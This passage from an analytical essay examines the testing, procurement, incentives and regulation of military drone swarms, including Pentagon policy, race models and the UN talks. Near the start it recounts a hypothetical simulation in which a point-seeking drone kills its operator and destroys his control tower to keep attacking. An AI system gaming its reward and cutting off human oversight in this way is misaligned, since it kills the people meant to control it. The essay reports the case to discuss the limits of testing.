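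A much more famous test failure was only a thought experiment. At a London conference in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, seemed to describe a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying air defences. The drone killed its operator when he vetoed some attacks and, after being told not to do that, destroyed the tower he used to communicate with it. News outlets around the world repeated the story. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation, and Hamilton explained that the scenario was hypothetical, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

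The story is therefore not evidence that a drone has ever behaved this way, and it can't be used to estimate how likely one is to do so. It does illustrate a limit of simulation. Testers could discover such behaviour only if their simulator let the drone attack the operator and his tower. If they had left the operator out, the drone would have passed the test.

Wood argues that the discovery would have been a success for testing even if the story had been true, because the drone would have failed its review and gone back to the engineers. He worries that public outrage over every setback leads companies to hide their failures. That is a good reason to tolerate failures on the test range. But outsiders can tell a normal setback from a dangerous pattern only if companies and armies publish enough results, including how many tests they ran.

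### What the Pentagon requires

The main American policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. One of its stated purposes is to make failures less likely and less harmful. It requires testers to try the hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and to look for unexpected behaviour. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get the operator's input before continuing. When developers change a weapon after testing, they must check that its safety features still work.

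Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior civilian officials and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before development and again before use. Exceptions include semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode and some supervised defensive weapons. A swarm like the one in Maryland, for which a person chose the target, could therefore skip this review, but it would need one if its operators could switch it to choosing its own targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

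The 2023 version grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for deciding whether a project needs approval, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Wood notes that the new version calls for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It doesn't set numbers for them, so two programmes could both comply after very different amounts of testing.

The directive remained in force throughout 2025. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing.

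The deadline passed on 3 September without a widely reported new version. One may still exist, since the Pentagon revised its rules for choosing targets in April without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The wording of any update matters as much as its testing rules, because under the current directive the definition of "autonomous weapons" determines which weapons need the senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, warns that people can't agree on what the term means.

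Even with good rules, people have to check the test results. Since 1983 the Pentagon has had an independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office reviews test plans for major weapons and reports to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from about 94 people to 46, saying this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The armed services conduct most of the tests themselves, so the cut does not necessarily mean fewer test flights, but it leaves fewer independent experts to catch errors such as counting one test of 1,000 drones as 1,000 trials.

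On 30 September 2026, Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new Pentagon command for autonomous weapons within a year. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that a joint task force involved in the project will handle operational testing as well as training and deployment. Its staff would know the drones well, but they would be judging weapons that they also had to get into service.

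In a letter of 19 October, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale." Competitions can show which drones fly further or hit more targets, but they are a poor way to find rare failures. A swarm that completes ten demonstrations without a dangerous fault could still have one in as many as a quarter of its flights. Combat would provide many more flights in realistic conditions, but a swarm that mistook civilians for soldiers there could kill them.

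## Do military incentives reduce the risk or raise it?

Nobody can prove a large swarm safe before using it, so much depends on how much risk an army will accept. Some people expect self-interest to make armies careful, because a swarm that attacks the wrong targets is a bad weapon. Others expect war and competition to push armies into using swarms too early. Both incentives are real, but they apply to different kinds of accident.

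### Reasons to hold back

A commander plans an attack around what each unit will do, so a swarm that might do something else is of little use to him, and even less near his own troops. After the Tornado accident, the US Army put its Patriots on standby within ten days, in the middle of an invasion. Soldiers can also stop using a weapon they don't trust, as Ukrainian forces reportedly did with some of Anduril's drones.

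A visible accident can end a programme. The Vivid Sydney festival cancelled its drone shows after the crash described earlier, although nobody was hurt. If an armed swarm killed people at a base in its own country, the public reaction would probably be much stronger, and the officers and companies responsible could lose their careers and contracts.

All of this depends on someone on the army's side noticing the failure and suffering from it. Ukrainian troops noticed that the drones crashed and missed. If a drone destroys a farmhouse far behind enemy lines and reports hitting a command post, its owners may never learn of the mistake.

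Even when militaries learn that they have harmed foreigners, it can cost them little. Eight years after the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million, a small fraction of the price of the ship, without admitting liability.

### Reasons to hurry

Jamming gives armies a reason to use autonomous drones. Suppose it stops half of an army's piloted drones, so that 50 out of every 100 hit their targets. Jamming doesn't stop autonomous drones, but their software selects the wrong object one time in five, so 80 out of every 100 hit the right target and 20 hit something else. The army destroys 30 more targets than it would with piloted drones, and most of the harm from the errors falls on people near the 20 wrong objects.

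An army short of soldiers also gains a lot from swarms if one operator can direct 25 drones. A company earns money when it delivers drones that pass the customer's trials, but another year spent looking for rare faults earns it nothing unless the contract pays for the search.

Secrecy makes rushed deployment look safer than it is. Australian investigators published a detailed account of the Melbourne light-show accident, so other operators could learn from it. If a military swarm almost attacks a village, the army has a good reason to hide this from the enemy, and it also has a less justifiable reason to hide it from its own legislature. Other units may then repeat the mistake, and the officials who decide whether to buy more drones will see a safety record that omits the incident.

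### How both can be true

In a hypothetical case, a force gains 10 units of benefit by fielding a swarm early but accepts a 1% chance of an accident that would do 200 units of harm to the force and 2,000 to everyone else.

force's expected loss = 0.01 × 200 = 2

total expected loss = 0.01 × (200 + 2,000) = 22

The force comes out 8 units ahead, so it fields the swarm, even though the total expected loss is more than twice the gain. It has correctly counted the danger to itself but left out the harm to other people.

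A force that follows its own interests would hold back only if the chance of an accident were at least 5%, the point at which its own expected loss reaches 10. The total expected loss reaches 10 when the chance is only about 0.45%. Between these two figures, the force will field a swarm that is expected to do more harm than good. It will also skip some worthwhile precautions. If further testing cost 3 units and halved the chance of an accident, it would save 11 units in total, but only 1 of those would be the force's own, so the force would not pay for it.

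The result depends heavily on who suffers the loss. In every row of this table, the gain is 10 and the total expected loss is 22.

| Accident | Chance | Cost to the force's own side | Cost to others | Own expected loss | Does the force field the swarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fratricide | 1% | 2,000 | 200 | 20 | No |
| Deaths of foreign civilians | 1% | 200 | 2,000 | 2 | Yes |
| A war started by mistake | 0.01% | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2 | Yes |

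Military incentives therefore reduce the risk of fratricide most, and the risks of escalation and harm to foreign civilians least. A war would badly hurt the force's own country, so its government has a strong reason to fear one. But no test programme could measure a one-in-10,000 chance that a malfunction starts a war, and the officer in charge of the drones may treat that chance as zero.

Real armies care about foreign civilians to some extent, because of law, conscience, allies and bad publicity. In the example, these concerns would have to raise the force's own loss from 200 to 1,000 before it held back. An army also has more reason to be careful when its swarm is over its own towns, where a malfunction endangers its own citizens, than when it is over an enemy's.

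An army's efforts to protect its own troops don't always protect anyone else. The radio beacons mentioned earlier would reduce friendly fire, but they would also remove one of the army's main reasons to make the software better at recognising civilians.

### When a rival may field first

Now suppose two hostile forces face the same choice, and each one's gain of 10 comes at the other's expense. If both field swarms, the gains cancel out, but each force still has its own expected loss of 2. The table gives the result for one force.

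| | The rival waits | The rival fields a swarm |
|---|---|---|
| The force waits | 0 | −10 |
| The force fields a swarm | +8 | −2 |

Whatever the rival does, the force is 8 units better off with a swarm. The same is true for the rival, so both field swarms and end up with −2, when both could have had 0 by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The expected harm to everyone else doubles from 20 to 40.

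Published models of technology races treat safety as a matter of degree. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, imagine two states competing to build a powerful military technology. Each starts with a research capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. Its chance of winning is

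chance that state 1 wins = e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the winner is random, and if m is very large, the state with the better performance almost always wins. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful winner gets a payoff of 1, its rival gets 1 − η, and after a disaster both get 0. η (eta) measures enmity. When η is 1, a state regards its rival's success as no better than a disaster.

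Suppose each state knows the other's capability and the smallest lead decides the race. The leading state's safety level is then its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a lead of 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster if that state wins. With a lead of 0.45 the chance is 50%, and with a lead of 0.9 it is zero. These figures depend on the model's arbitrary scale and are not forecasts, but they illustrate why close races between bitter enemies are the most dangerous.

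Better information about a rival's progress can reduce the risk or raise it. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may cut corners on safety when they learn they are close. Bad information can also do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the 1950s missile race, when the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

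The model fits drone swarms imperfectly. It assumes that a disaster hurts all states equally, whereas in the fielding example other people bear ten times as much harm as the force does. States in the model therefore have more reason to be careful than a swarm's owner. In other ways the model overstates the risk. It has one winner and one prize, but many armies can own swarms, and being a few months ahead will rarely decide a war. It also assumes that safety always reduces performance, but a drone that is better at telling a tank from a bus is both safer and more useful.

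Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study when rivals would slow down without anyone forcing them to. Their players are two AI firms, though they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each firm can race, pause or choose any speed in between, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, measured as a fraction of the top racing speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The strategy of restraint makes sense only if

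effective hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

The effective hazard is roughly the yearly chance of disaster if both firms race. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The right-hand side is therefore the extra growth in profits each firm would get if both raced instead of keeping pace with safety research. If racing raised profits by 10% a year and safety research moved at half the top speed, the hazard would have to be at least 5% a year.

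When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern in which neither firm would gain by changing course alone. At intermediate levels either racing or restraint can last, and when the hazard is high only restraint can. The firms hold back because of the danger to themselves, and a swarm that mainly endangers foreigners puts its owner in much less danger. Armies also routinely hide new weapons, and Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

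People seem to react to competition in a similar way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simple race chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. But they were playing a game in which they commanded no army and no lives were at risk. A state that is behind also need not be reckless. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

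### What the Pentagon is buying

The largest recent American programme for small attack drones, Drone Dominance, focuses mostly on speed and price. Military Times' *Pentagon taps 25 firms for small, cheap attack drone competition* (2026) describes a plan to spend $1.1 billion over four phases and buy hundreds of thousands of single-use drones by 2027. Hegseth wrote in a July 2025 memo, which the Pentagon quoted when it announced the competitors, that "Lethality will not be hindered by self-imposed restrictions."

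Military operators began testing drones from 25 companies at Fort Benning, Georgia, on 18 February 2026 and were due to finish in early March. The Pentagon planned to order 30,000 drones at $5,000 each from the 12 best companies, for delivery within five months. By the last phase, it wants 150,000 drones at $2,300 each from only five companies. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a second round of tests.

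As drone prices fall, extra safety equipment becomes harder to justify. Suppose a second sensor to check the drone's position costs $200. It would add 4% to the price of a $5,000 drone, but almost 9% to the price of a $2,300 drone. A company that left the sensor out could underbid one that included it, unless the Pentagon required it.

Military Times lists prices, quantities and dates but no safety conditions. The contracts may contain some, and drones that choose their own targets still fall under Directive 3000.09. The trials should also expose drones that crash or miss, since soldiers fly them. But the first round lasted only a few weeks, too short to reveal rare failures.

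Most of these drones are not yet part of a swarm. The first phase tests drones individually, but Swarm Defense (2026), one of the competitors, says the last two phases require an operator to control several at once. If so, a company that can't reduce the number of operators will drop out. Swarm Defense grew out of a light-show business and says its software lets one person control thousands of drones without collisions. Its eight years of shows may support the claim about collisions, but they aren't evidence that the drones would attack the right targets. According to Shephard Media's *The new generation of defence companies emerging from the US UAV boom*, the company has an order worth at least $25 million for 4,000 drones with munitions.

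The Pentagon's Swarm Forge initiative deals more directly with swarms. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that 25 companies, chosen from a record 133 submissions, would demonstrate or observe autonomous systems at Camp Blanding in Florida from 22 to 26 June 2026. All of them would receive contracts to continue. The organisers say these events move systems rapidly from testing to deployment and that they will maintain human oversight. That could mean a person approving every attack or one person watching hundreds of drones, which are very different levels of control.

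The Pentagon's drone programmes reward low prices, fast delivery and fewer operators, while any reward for avoiding rare accidents is much harder to find. This doesn't prove that the Pentagon is being careless. Buying many cheap drones is a reasonable response to the war in Ukraine, and a person can still fly each one.

### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine has stronger reasons than any other country to deploy drone swarms quickly, yet its known combat swarms are small and an operator still chooses the targets. The reason could be caution, since many of the civilians near the front are Ukrainian. It could equally be that radio networks for larger groups are hard to build, so Ukraine is weak evidence that incentives produce restraint. Russia has less reason for such caution when its V2U drones attack Ukrainian territory, because most of the civilians nearby are not its own.

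Activists say there are only a few cases so far of armies using drones that can attack independently, according to an Associated Press report in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes other countries' armed forces moving money into autonomous systems and drone defences after seeing the results in Ukraine. If governments conclude that the new weapons favour the attacker, each will worry that waiting gives its enemy the advantage. Technology from the war is also spreading. iPress, a Ukrainian news site that cites Forbes, reports that Swarmer and the American company Powerus have partnered to offer the Pentagon drones that one pilot can control as a group. The president of Powerus says the aim is not to remove the human.

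The evidence on China is weaker. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a general survey of AI risks, states that China and Russia have set 2028 to 2030 as their target for major military automation. The claim is second-hand, and we can infer little from a target date about which weapons an army has or how carefully it tests them. Swarm Defense, an American competitor of Chinese drone makers, says that Chinese companies dominate world drone production, which would make it easier for China to build large swarms, but it has an interest in saying so. American planners may therefore be racing against a rival whose progress they can only estimate, as they were in the 1950s.

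### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest test so far of whether suppliers can restrain military use of their AI involves Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. During talks over a $200 million contract, Anthropic wanted to prevent the use of its AI for autonomous weapons and for surveillance of Americans, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The Pentagon refused to accept any limits from a private contractor. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from certain military contracts.

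Anthropic argues that current AI models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions without a person. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "any lawful purpose". The Pentagon says that private companies should not dictate how the military operates. Government lawyers also argued, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), that if a supplier restricts its software, commanders can't be sure how they may use it, and it might stop working during an operation.

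The courts have not settled the matter. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation in March 2026 and ruled against it in August, calling it "illegal and baseless." Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September. The two rulings concern different laws. The California case depended on a narrow definition of a supply-chain risk: an adversary that may sabotage government systems. The law in the appeal covers any person who can deny or disrupt the operation of the technology, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article that quotes Bloomberg Law. The August ruling remained in effect after the appeal.

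Anthropic and the Pentagon are both worried about reliability, but Anthropic fears that a weapon will attack when it shouldn't, while the Pentagon fears that software will refuse when it should obey. Neither court ruling establishes whether Claude could safely choose targets, because the courts were deciding how the government may treat a supplier.

The case shows that a company can refuse to supply an autonomous weapon, but that refusing can be expensive. Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost the company billions of dollars. A small drone maker that depends on one Pentagon order would find it much harder to refuse, and if it did, the Pentagon could buy from a competitor.

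### The UN talks

Governments could also agree to hold off on fielding swarms. In the example with two forces, an agreement would work if its penalty for fielding a swarm exceeded the 8 units each force gains by doing so. It might also work if each side could detect cheating early enough to respond before the other gained much.

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. At the previous review conference, in 2021, members referred the question back to a group of experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* ("International community fails to outlaw so-called killer robots") reports that Russia did not want to commit itself in advance. The United States preferred a non-binding text, which it said would help clarify existing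 law and promote responsible behaviour.

The latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts has two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity.

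About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report carried by Business Standard. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to stop machines from killing without human control or accountability. Support in principle is wider, with 163 states backing a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee in October that called for negotiations.

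The supporters want rules before the weapons become too common to regulate. The Associated Press attributes Russian and US opposition to a wish for more freedom to develop such weapons. This fits the fielding example, because a ban would take an advantage away from a country that is building large swarms. A country that doesn't expect to own them would lose little and gain some protection from other people's accidents.

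Some observers and former military officers suggest negotiating outside the convention, so that no single state can veto an agreement. Campaigners point to the treaty against anti-personnel mines, which willing states agreed before putting pressure on the rest. A similar treaty would not bind the states most likely to build large swarms unless they joined, but it could make such swarms harder to export and to justify in public.

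Any agreement would also need a way to detect violations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a Cold War treaty used radiation detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. AI has no comparable physical signature. A drone that waits for a person's approval before attacking and one that doesn't may differ by a single software setting, which the owner could change after the inspectors leave. A limit on the number of armed drones would be easier to check and would cap the harm from a malfunction, though small drones are easy to hide and a factory can make thousands more in a few weeks.
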